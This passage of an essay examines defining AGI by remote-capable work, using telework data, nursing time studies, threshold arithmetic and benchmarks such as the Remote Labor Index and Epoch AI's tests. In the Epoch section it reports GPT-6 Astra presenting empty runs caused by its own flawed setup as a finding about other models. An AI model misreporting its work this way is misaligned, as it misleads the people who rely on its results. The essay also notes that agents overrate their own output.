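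Measuring hours instead of people gives less consistent results. *How Remote Work is Reshaping the Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2025) compares the sources. In September 2024, remote work made up 16.4% of all hours in the official survey but 27.7% of paid workdays in the survey that Barrero and colleagues run. The Council could not explain the difference. Using telework as evidence of how much work is remote-capable therefore means accepting an uncertainty of that size.

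Remote workers are also better paid. The Council of Economic Advisers found that their hourly wage was 74% higher than other workers', before adjusting for education or occupation. Just under half of the best-paid tenth of workers teleworked at least sometimes, compared with 6.5% of the worst-paid tenth. If teleworkers work about as many hours as everyone else, the fifth or so of workers who telework earn roughly a third of all wages. Some of that pay is for days in the office, so the share of wages earned remotely is smaller.

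The gap between how much work people could do from home and how much they do there varies greatly by occupation. The table compares Dingel and Neiman's estimates with official 2024 telework data reported in KVIA's *Who got to work remotely in 2024 and who didn't* (2025).

| Occupation group | Jobs that people could do entirely from home (Dingel and Neiman) | Workers who teleworked in 2024 (KVIA) |
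|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% | 68.5% |
| Education and libraries | 98% | 15% |
| Management | 87% | Nearly 40% |
| Healthcare professionals | 5% | 13.5% |
| Transport | 3% | 2% |
| Construction | 0% | 2.7% |
| Food preparation and serving | 0% | 1.4% |

Teachers went back to their classrooms, as one would expect. Healthcare is more surprising, because more people telework than Dingel and Neiman's test classifies as able to. The reason is again that the official survey counts people who do only part of their job from home, while the test applies to whole jobs. A doctor who sees some patients by video or does paperwork at home counts as a teleworker in the survey, but the job still fails the test.

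Job ads show how much remote work employers are willing to promise. For *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) had people read 10,000 short extracts from job ads and say whether each offered at least one day a week of remote work. They trained a small language model on the answers and ran it on nearly 600 million ads from five English-speaking countries. The model classified 98% of unseen extracts correctly. The share of American ads offering remote work rose from about 3.5% in 2019 to between 9% and 10% in mid-2026. In the United Kingdom it reached nearly 17%.

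These shares are lower than the telework rates, partly because an ad covers only a new job and partly because many employers allow remote work without advertising it, but they are more useful for comparing occupations. In occupations that Dingel and Neiman consider suitable for home working, an average of 16% of American ads offered it in 2025, compared with 4% in the unsuitable ones. The classification therefore predicts remote offers on average, but both groups vary widely. The share ranged from almost zero to 59% among the suitable occupations and reached 38% among the unsuitable ones. About a third of ads for travel agents, whom Dingel and Neiman classify as unsuitable, offered remote work both before and after the pandemic. Kindergarten teachers, whom they classify as suitable, had one of the lowest shares of any job.

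Employers in the same business also make very different choices. In 2022 both Boeing and Lockheed Martin offered remote work in about half of their ads for managers. By 2025 Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all such ads and Boeing in about 10%. Differences in what managers at the two firms could do from home are unlikely to explain this gap. Hansen and colleagues conclude that in many occupations, suitability for remote work depends on how an organisation designs its jobs as well as on technology.

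For a definition of AGI, this means that telework rates can't serve as the denominator. A Boeing manager who must be in the office five days a week probably reads similar documents and joins similar calls to one at Lockheed Martin. If an AI system could do that work for Lockheed Martin, Boeing's attendance policy wouldn't make it physical work at Boeing. Telework rates are a rough minimum for the share of work that can be done remotely, since employers already pay people to do that work over an internet connection.

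Remote work does lose some of what happens in an office, though. The Council of Economic Advisers cites research suggesting that less experienced workers miss out on feedback and mentoring when they work remotely. An AI system connected to a company only by its files and messages might have a similar gap, because it could read the final draft of a contract but would miss the conversation in the corridor that explained why a clause was there.

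### Why remote-capable doesn't mean automatable

A remote-capable job is one that a person could do from home, but it is automatable only if a machine could do it without the person. An AI system needs no body to do a job that a person can do entirely on a computer, but it might still do the job badly. Clients might also insist on a human, as many people would with a therapist, even one they meet only by video.

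The jobs that can be done from home, the jobs that can be moved to another country and the jobs that can be automated are different sets. Plenty of work can be automated but not done from home. Textile workers can't do their jobs from home, for example, but power looms and spinning machines took over much of that work during the Industrial Revolution. Textile jobs are also easy to move to another country, which Dingel and Neiman give as the reason they couldn't reuse an existing index of jobs that companies could send abroad.

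Remote-capable jobs seem more exposed to AI than others. *Remote Work and AI* (Gallacher, 2024) compares Dingel and Neiman's classification with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI. The measure links uses of AI, such as recognising images or translating text, to the abilities that O*NET lists for the occupation. It doesn't distinguish between AI helping a worker and AI replacing one.

Across 646 occupations, those with higher exposure were much more likely to be remote-capable. The exposure scale runs from about −2 to 2. In Gallacher's simplest model, an occupation in the middle of the scale had roughly a 24% chance of being remote-capable, compared with 73% for an occupation one point higher and 4% for one a point lower. This is what one would expect if both measures mostly capture work with information.

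Gallacher then added a score for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to assist the people in an occupation rather than replace them. Most occupations score between 0.3 and 0.8. Among occupations with equal exposure, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about one-third lower odds of being remote-capable. He suggests that AI could completely take over customer service, which can be done remotely, but might help surgeons, who work in person, with diagnosis and planning without replacing them.

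If Gallacher is right, AI is more likely to replace people in remote-capable jobs than to help them. A surgeon can use AI for some tasks but still has to do the ones that need hands, while a customer service agent's job has no such tasks. This would make a computer-work definition a fairly good guide to where AI could replace whole jobs, even though the fact that a job can be done remotely doesn't prove that AI can do it.

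The evidence for this is thin. Gallacher's paper is an unfinished draft, and when he grouped the occupations into 22 broad categories, the link with complementarity was no longer statistically significant. He also relied on Dingel and Neiman's classification, so kindergarten teachers count as remote and travel agents don't. A study of Japan during the pandemic concluded the opposite, that AI and remote work are complements, although its measure of automation predates generative AI.

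A more basic limitation of the exposure scores is that they come from descriptions of jobs, not from giving an AI system the work and checking the result. Gallacher looked for an effect on employment and found no detectable difference in growth between remote-capable occupations and others from 2022 to 2023. ChatGPT had been available for only about a year by then, so this is very little evidence about whether AI could do the jobs.

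## How does leaving out physical work change the threshold for AGI?

Leaving out physical work more than halves the amount of work an AI system must be able to do to count as AGI. This follows from Dingel and Neiman's estimate that 37% of jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, can be done remotely, and from Epoch AI's estimate that 34% of tasks can. The calculations below are arithmetic on those three figures and do not appear in either source.

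### Half of remote-capable work, or half of all work?

If "most" means half, a system meets a computer-work definition by doing half of remote-capable work, which is 18.5% of all jobs, 23% of all wages or 17% of all tasks. An all-work definition with the same threshold requires 50% of jobs, wages or tasks. A system that could do all remote-capable work and nothing else would not meet it, because that work makes up only 37% of jobs, 46% of wages and 34% of tasks.

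An AI that could do only remote work would need to do some in-person work to reach a 50% threshold. Measured by wages, it would be 4 percentage points short. In-person jobs earn 54% of wages, so it would need to do jobs that earn 4/54, or about 7%, of in-person wages. Measured by jobs, it would need to do 13/63, or about 21%, of in-person jobs, and measured by tasks, 16/66, or about 24%, of in-person tasks.

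With a threshold of 90%, the all-work definition becomes much harder to meet:

| | Jobs | Wages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-capable share of all work | 37% | 46% | 34% |
| Share of all work needed for a computer-work definition set at half | 18.5% | 23% | 17% |
| Share of all work needed for a computer-work definition set at 90% | 33% | 41% | 31% |
| Share of in-person work also needed for an all-work definition set at half | 21% | 7% | 24% |
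| Share of in-person work also needed for an all-work definition set at 90% | 84% | 81% | 85% |

The choice of which work to count affects the requirement more than the threshold or the measure does. Counting only remote-capable work divides the requirement by 2.2 for wages, 2.7 for jobs and 2.9 for tasks. Raising the threshold from half to 90% multiplies it by 1.8, and switching from tasks to wages, the change of measure with the largest effect, multiplies it by about 1.35. Remote-capable work accounts for only 46% of wages, so even a definition that required all of it would be less demanding, in wages, than one that required half of all work.

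This ranking holds for the US as a whole but not for every area. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 66% of wages in the San Jose area come from jobs that can be done remotely. Leaving out in-person jobs there would reduce the requirement in wages by a factor of only 1.5, so the threshold would matter more than the choice of which work to count.

The 7% figure is sensitive to how jobs are classified, because 46% is so close to half. Dingel and Neiman's hand-scored alternative puts remote-capable jobs at 42% of wages, which would double the share of in-person work needed to reach half, from 7% to 14%. If the threshold is half of jobs instead of half of wages, the same switch raises the share from 21% to 26%.

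These sums measure how much work a definition covers, not how hard that work is. The last tenth of remote-capable work presumably includes some of the most difficult desk projects, so the step from half to 90% could take developers far more effort than a factor of 1.8 suggests.

### A nurse's shift

The totals for jobs and wages also put each job in one of two groups, though many jobs, such as nursing, belong partly in both. For *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care* (Sumner, Chew and colleagues, 2026), observers followed nurses through whole shifts on three general wards in a Singapore hospital and timed 27 kinds of activity. Registered nurses on the day shift averaged 834 minutes of activity in 690 minutes, because they often did two things at once. Excluding breaks, they averaged 770 minutes of activity.

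Sumner and colleagues divided the activities into care given directly to patients and everything else. For a definition of AGI it is more useful to sort them by whether the nurse had to be there:

| Activity of a registered nurse on a day shift | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Records, administration, discharge paperwork, and calls or messages | 287 | 37% |
| Talking with colleagues in person, including handovers, meetings and teaching | 230 | 30% |
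| Talking with patients and answering their calls | 47 | 6% |
| Hands-on care and watching patients | 206 | 27% |

Over an eight-hour day, those proportions would give about three hours of computer and phone work, nearly two and a half hours with colleagues, half an hour of talking with patients and a little over two hours of hands-on care.

A nurse's work is harder to sort when the day is taken hour by hour. In a hypothetical shift that follows the pattern Sumner and colleagues recorded, the nurse reads patients' records at nine in the morning, which is computer work. At eleven, during the morning peak in hands-on care, the nurse gives out medicines and enters each dose in the record at the same time, so a single minute contains both kinds of work. At two the nurse and a doctor agree a discharge plan at the desk, which would have been computer work if they had done it by phone. At seven,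 during the evening peak, the nurse helps a patient to eat, which no definition based on computer work covers.

Defining AGI by computer work would require an AI system to do the tasks that take up 37% of this nurse's time. Defining it by all cognitive work would add the conversations and raise the share to 73%.

The figures would differ in another hospital. *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, an Italian study of medical and surgical wards, found that registered nurses spent about 45% of their time on direct care and 24% on indirect care. Part of the difference may come from how observers classify time. The Italian study counted walking around the ward separately, while Sumner and colleagues usually counted the walk to a bedside as part of the care that followed.

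Registered nurses also passed the 60% test that Patwardhan and colleagues used to pick digital occupations for GDPval. In Singapore, they spent only 37% of their working minutes at a screen or on the phone. The countries and methods differ, but a gap that wide suggests labelling a job's tasks can make bedside work look more digital than it is.

### Conversations in the same room

On the blog Astral Codex Ten, someone proposed defining AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader replied that plumbers need a lot of knowledge but also have to climb under houses, while psychiatrists do nothing physical but would still be very hard to replace with a machine that said the same things. The reader added that if "knowledge work" means work that needs only knowledge, there may be fewer such jobs than people think.

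Psychiatry is the harder case for a computer-work definition. The job is almost entirely thinking and talking, but some patients want to talk to a person who is in the room. The definition could count only conversations that people in the occupation already hold by phone or video, which would include a psychiatrist's video appointments but exclude ward visits. This rule can be checked, but the total work an AI is measured against would change with people's habits.

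A hospital in Singapore is developing "virtual nurses" who would work remotely. They might monitor vital signs, coordinate discharges or teach patients how to look after themselves. If the project succeeds, more nursing will count as computer work even though patients need the same care.

Davidson's (2023) *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report on how quickly AI might go from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it, limits how much a definition should allow work to be rearranged for AI. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily" perform a task only if adapting the work to it would be profitable and organisations could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority. By that standard, moving handovers to a video call would probably qualify, while rebuilding a hospital around remote staff would not.

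### Physical work done by remote control

Remotely operated port cranes count under Amodei's definition but probably not under definitions limited to cognitive work. If a company sold a robot that a person at home could steer well enough to cook a meal or tile a roof, cooking and roofing would also become work that a person could do with a computer and an internet connection. A definition with that wording would then cover almost the whole economy, and an AI system that met it one year could fail it the next without having changed. The definition therefore has to specify which equipment counts. The obvious choice is the equipment that employers ordinarily used on a stated date.

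### Human hands following an AI's instructions

An AI system could also get physical work done by telling a person what to do. For example, a helper with no training in plumbing could wear a headset with a camera while the AI looks at the leak, decides which part has failed and tells the helper which valve to close. The pipe would get fixed, but it is unclear how much of the plumber's job the AI would have done.

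Definitions differ on whether an AI gets credit for a plumbing repair when a helper does the physical work. The AI Impacts survey is about unaided machines, so the AI gets no credit. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that could in principle be done remotely "or is done by the human brain". For its example of a plumber, this includes seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do "second by second". Under that definition, the AI did the plumber's cognitive work, even though the helper did the rest.

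The answer affects the threshold because, as calculated earlier, an AI that does every remote-capable job needs to replace about 7% of in-person wages to reach half of all wages. Suppose a plumber costs $40 an hour and a helper who follows the AI's instructions through a headset costs $37. The AI has then replaced 7.5% of the wage. If employers could save that much across all in-person jobs, an AI with no body that also did every remote-capable job would meet a definition of AGI that requires doing most of all work, physical work included, measured by wages. People who insist that AGI must include physical work probably don't have that in mind.

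A headset probably could not do this in every trade. A worker who is told which fitting to tighten may still lack the practised hands to tighten it in a cramped space, and spoken instructions are too slow to guide movements second by second. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore counts as "cognitive" some things that a headset could not supply. A definition based on computer work can avoid this problem by counting only advice that workers already get by phone or video, such as from a manufacturer's helpline.

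### Should a definition count tasks, hours or whole jobs?

There are three obvious ways to count mixed jobs, and they give very different shares for a nurse's work. In the Singapore study, six of the 26 activities other than breaks are computer or phone work, or 23%. Measured in minutes, the share is 37%. If only wholly remote occupations count, the share is zero, because somebody has to be on the ward.

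Counting tasks is the easiest method, because O*NET already lists them. But the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the Singapore list had split data entry into five activities, one each for medicines, vital signs, procedures, notes and orders, 10 of 30 activities would be computer work. The share would rise from 23% to 33%, although the nurse's day would be the same.

Task weights correct only a little for differences in how much time tasks take. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues weighted each task by the average of its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum. A task rated 7 out of 7 for frequency, 3 out of 5 for importance and 80 out of 100 for relevance scores (1 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3, or 0.80. A rare but critical task rated 1, 5 and 90 on the same scales scores 0.68. The frequent task therefore gets only about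 a sixth more weight, although it may take up hundreds of times as many hours in a year.

Counting hours avoids this. Davidson also weights each task by the money people earned while doing it, which is each person's time on it multiplied by their hourly pay. If a nurse earning $45 an hour spends three hours a day on records, the records add $135 a day to the denominator and the hands-on care adds nothing. This weighting measures economic value directly and still counts the computer work in mixed jobs.

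Hardly anyone has the data. Sumner and colleagues needed ten trained observers to cover 48 shifts, and pairs of observers watching the same nurse agreed on the activity in 78% to 84% of the 30-second intervals. Registered nurses also did two things at once for 209 minutes of an average day shift, so an AI that took over the typing would not free up all the minutes they spent typing.

Counting only fully remote occupations gives the threshold that is easiest to check, because an employer can give the AI the whole job and see whether anyone has to step in. *AI Timelines*, a dialogue that Habryka introduced and summarised, takes this approach. In it, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of "current fully remote jobs". That may be a small share of all work. Only 10.5% of workers teleworked for all their hours in 2025,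 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 99% of that is about 10% of workers. A threshold of half of all remote-capable jobs would cover more, at 18.5% of jobs. If "fully remote" instead means jobs that people could do remotely, 99% comes to nearly 37% of jobs, so the phrase needs a definition.

Weighted hours are the best basis for defining AGI because they count each mixed job in proportion to its cognitive work. Whole remote jobs are a better test of whether a system has reached AGI, because the system must do them without a person to catch its mistakes. An AI that handles only a nurse's paperwork can rely on the nurse to notice errors.

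### Why the denominator needs a date

Work tends to get cheaper when machines take it over, which can shrink its share of the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of farming, which made up most of the output of many pre-industrial societies and is now 1–2% of American output. The share can also grow, as it did for British textiles during the Industrial Revolution. If a definition of AGI is based on shares of the current economy, AI therefore changes the economy it is measured against.

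Suppose an economy pays $46 in wages for remote-capable work and $54 for in-person work. An AI system then takes over half of the remote-capable work, worth $23, and does it for $1 of computing. Measured against the original remote-capable wages, the AI can do half the work, which meets a threshold of "most" if that means at least half. Measured against what people now earn, it can do almost nothing, because the $23 is no longer anyone's wage. Adding the AI's own cost to the total doesn't help much, since its $1 is only about 4% of the $24 that employers now spend on remote-capable work. If the total is updated as jobs are automated, a system could automate one job after another without getting closer to the AGI threshold.

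Fixing the date of the tasks solves this. Davidson uses the economic value of tasks in 2020. In a comment under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo uses the tasks of 2023 and separates three events: AI could do 99% of the tasks that people could do remotely, AI could do 99% of all tasks, and AI actually does 99% of all tasks. The three events share a date and a threshold, so they differ only in which work counts and whether anyone has put the AI to use.

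Some people object to defining AGI by the tasks humans did at a fixed date. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, ParrotRobot argues that people living after the automation of remote work wouldn't say that AGI had arrived, because they would see that AI still couldn't do most of what humans did at that time. Ordinary software might also automate half of today's tasks over many years, and nobody would call that AGI. Another commenter in the discussion has the opposite worry. If AI remote workers became almost free while people were still paid for physical work, a measure based on current spending would give AI a tiny number. It would also give tiny numbers to both farm machinery, which transformed how people live, and top hats, which didn't.

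ParrotRobot has a point about old dates. Tractors and combine harvesters now do most of the work of a society that mostly farmed, and they are not general intelligence. A recent date makes this much less of a problem. Requiring one system to do the work also helps, because it stops a growing collection of separate programs from qualifying. The current economy is still the right denominator for measuring how much work is left for people.

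Of the recent years, 2024 is a reasonable choice. Employers had settled into new habits after the pandemic, AI had probably taken over little work outright, and Patwardhan and colleagues used wage figures from May of that year, so the pay data exist. The wording below adopts it. Other people could sensibly choose half instead of 90%, or expert instead of typical workers, but they would have to change a visible number or word to do so:

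A single AI system is AGI for computer work if it can do at least 90% of the remote-capable work that people did for pay in the United States in 2024, with each task weighted by the hours people spent on it that year multiplied by their hourly pay. Remote-capable work means tasks that a person could have done from home with a computer, a phone and an internet connection, using equipment in ordinary use in 2024 and meeting the standards that customers and employers accepted that year. It includes the computer tasks within in-person jobs, conversations that people in the occupation commonly held by phone or video, and operating machines that people already ran remotely. It excludes physical work that a person does on the system's instructions. The system must do the work at least as well as the median experienced worker in the occupation, as judged by other workers in that occupation who don't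 know who or what did it. It must need no more supervision than that worker, cost no more, and require no more than a year of changes to how an employer operates. A system that can do all this qualifies even if nobody uses it.

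## How much remote work can AI systems do now?

In November 2026, the best AI system completed 41% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best system in October 2025, when the test began. The Center for AI Safety, a think tank that warns about risks from AI, built the test, called the Remote Labor Index, with the data company Scale AI. The index measures work that AI systems have actually done, unlike the exposure scores that Gallacher used.

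### What the Remote Labor Index tests

To build the test in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and the team paid them an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. After several rounds of checking, the team kept 240 projects, a few dozen of them from other sources. The projects cover 23 fields, and the largest include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

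Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished work. In one project, the freelancer worked from photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and reported spending 60 hours on it. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Together the projects cost $143,991.

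The AI system receives the brief and the files, and must hand in finished work without asking questions. Three people compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has a small flaw or lacks a minor part, the judges forgive the same fault in the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

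In the first round, the best system was Manus, a commercial AI agent. Most of the failures fell far short of acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' complaints from about 400 evaluations, and some work had several faults. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the AI systems' work, missing parts affected 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files affected 17.6%. In another 14.8%, the files were inconsistent, as when a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. One typical failure was a video that ran eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly sound effects and audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

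The successful projects were also cheap. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of the total $143,991, or 1.2%. The automation rate counts a $200 logo and a $10,000 design job equally, so it can differ considerably from the share of the work's value that an AI system can handle.

### From 6 projects to 99

The table gives the best score at four dates. The last column is arithmetic from the percentages.

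| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, was first listed at 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that score covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* later put it at 15.8%, which implies that it passed about three of the 22.

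Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, reproduces the top of the November leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 17.1%.

Scale Labs does not publish a margin of error for these scores. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the usual formula would give a margin of about six percentage points either way for Fable 5.2 and about five for the models just below it. With margins that size, Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Argon are too close to rank.

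The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, and it suggested on X that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The overall rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months fits that rate, at about four doublings, but the growth was uneven. The top score rose by less than two percentage points in the first few months, and the last doubling came from a single model while its closest rivals stayed near 21%. The score can double only once more, to about 83%. The claim about all remote work is a forecast, and Welingelichte Kringen points out that even the best model fell short of the professional on 58.7% of the projects.

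### Better models or better equipment?

Some of the rise comes from changes in how the evaluators ran the test. An AI model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it open files, run commands and use other programs. In the first round, sessions on the in-house scaffold lasted an hour by default, and computing cost an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI's review of three tests of paid work, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that this set-up made the models look worse than they were. The environments lacked much of the software that the projects needed, and models that had to make a video relied on a separate generator that couldn't render text accurately.

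By July 2026 the set-up was much more generous, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each model ran in its own developer's coding agent, with an added tool for looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics chip when the project needed one, and up to 24 hours. Because agents tend to rate their own work too highly, the evaluators added a second AI agent as a critic. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out.

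The Center for AI Safety didn't report rerunning an older model in the new set-up, so it's unclear exactly how much the set-up contributed to the rise to 41.3%. Two results suggest that it accounted for less than half of the rise. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4%. GPT-5.5, a capable OpenAI model from the same year as the model that scored 41.3%, scored only 6.3% with the full July set-up, including the critic.

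The models may still be at a disadvantage. Professionals can use Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on Linux, while the AI systems have to use free alternatives.

The evaluators allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. Professionals charged $200 or less for about half the projects, so a Fable 5 run that used its whole budget on one of those would have cost at least three-quarters as much as the human. That would meet the cost limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which is five times the cost of human labour. A definition that requires AI to be much cheaper than people would exclude some of this work.

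### Why do people still judge the results?

Paying people to inspect 240 projects for every new model is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge. This was an AI agent that opened both versions in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted its pass mark until it passed about 3% of the work by four older systems, close to the 3.3% that human judges had passed. It then ran the same judge on two newer models:

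| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might help in comparing them, but its absolute scores were useless. According to the Center for AI Safety, this is because judging the work requires much the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open a 3D model in the right program and look around inside it, and current agents are worst at operating professional software. One project, for example, asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive image with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

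The pass mark may have added to the error, because the team set it using four older systems that failed almost everything. With so few passes, the judge could match the human pass rate without being able to recognise good work. Newer models produce work that looks better on the surface, so more of it would pass.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their human judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team's other checks are more convincing. Team members re-examined every project that the judges had passed, and two of them judged 50 random projects again and found none that the judges had wrongly rejected.

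Those checks get harder as scores rise. Re-examining every passing project meant checking six for Manus and would mean checking 99 for Fable 5.2. In the first round, judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, and the faults were usually glaring. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to agree less often as the AI systems improved. The 41.3% score is therefore probably less reliable than the early scores. If polished work hides flaws that take longer to find, the score is more likely to be too high than too low.

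### Long projects aren't harder

People often describe an AI system's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can reliably complete. This assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety says this holds in particular fields such as coding, but not on the Remote Labor Index, where models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer.

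This is probably because working time depends on many things besides difficulty. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time game, but current models can't do either well. Digital art or code that would take a person hours may take a model minutes. Brand and Burnham looked at the public projects and thought the long ones mostly involved a lot of fiddly detail, which slows people down but not necessarily models.

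The evidence is still thin, because the July models passed between 15 and 38 projects each, which leaves only a few at each length. If the finding holds, it would remove one reason to expect a ceiling on the index, since the 100-hour projects wouldn't necessarily be the last that AI systems complete. It would also mean that a high score doesn't show that a system can sustain a long job. The brief for a 60-hour animation project stays fixed, whereas someone doing 60 hours of office work usually gets new instructions along the way.

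### Why other tests gave much higher scores

Brand and Burnham compared the index with two other tests of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from digital occupations. The company Mercor built APEX-Agents from the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
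| Where they come from | Freelancers' past projects | Professionals wrote them | Professionals wrote them, then made them harder for AI |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | An AI model, against a list of facts |
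| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Both the 4% and the 74% count the AI's work as a success if it is as good as the professional's or better, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the gap. A similar gap had appeared a few months earlier, when judges on GDPval preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to the professional's in 47% of cases and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, argued that that difference arose because GDPval's tasks come with detailed specifications, while freelance clients write vague briefs.

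That explanation is doubtful. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, and Brand and Burnham class both tests as giving the AI everything it needs. Brand and Burnham point instead to the longer projects and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. The second explanation is more likely, since success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer.

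The choice of projects also widened the gap. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little about progress. GDPval, by contrast, consists mostly of research and writing. A person who hires freelancers both for writing and for the kinds of projects in the index would find that AI's usefulness falls somewhere between what the two tests suggest.

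In September 2026, Mercor tested newer models on the public GDPval tasks and on an extended set that it had kept private. Five leading models scored 79% to 86% on the public tasks but 58% to 65% on the private ones. The private tasks may be harder, but Fable 5 had the lowest of the five scores on the public set and the highest on the private one, which fits better with some models having learned from the public tasks or similar material. The lower range is probably the better estimate of how these models would do on unfamiliar office tasks.

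APEX-Agents is the only one of the three that puts the AI in an untidy workplace. Its folders contain duplicates, half-finished documents and files from unrelated projects, and the model has to find the relevant ones. One task is to work out whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal under European law, and the folders also contain files on another client and on other countries' laws. The best score, 30%, dates from February 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, so current models would very likely do better.

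### AI systems as new employees at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

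*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with an average of 65%. The percentage is the share of items met on the checklist that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work behind the 65% average if a person had submitted it.

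The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but made a chart too crowded to read, while the designer's version was clean and simple.

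Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work. As with content writing on the Remote Labor Index, the test leaves out work that AI can do, so the score covers only the remaining tasks.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on real Epoch AI tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

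The model that passed 41% of freelance projects still fell short as an employee at a small research organisation. These results are compatible because a client can accept a logo without caring whether the designer understands the client's business, while a researcher who misreads a failed experiment makes the next month's work worse. However, Epoch AI's test is small, and its own staff set the standard. An organisation with more routine work might already find some of these models good enough.

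### Mollick's tests of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick tried Fable 5.2 on several projects before its release and wrote in One Useful Thing that it was "almost" AGI for intellectual work on a computer. In one project, he asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. It read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the joystick, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt.

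His other projects were further from programming:

- He told it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to parks and water projects before they went out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments.
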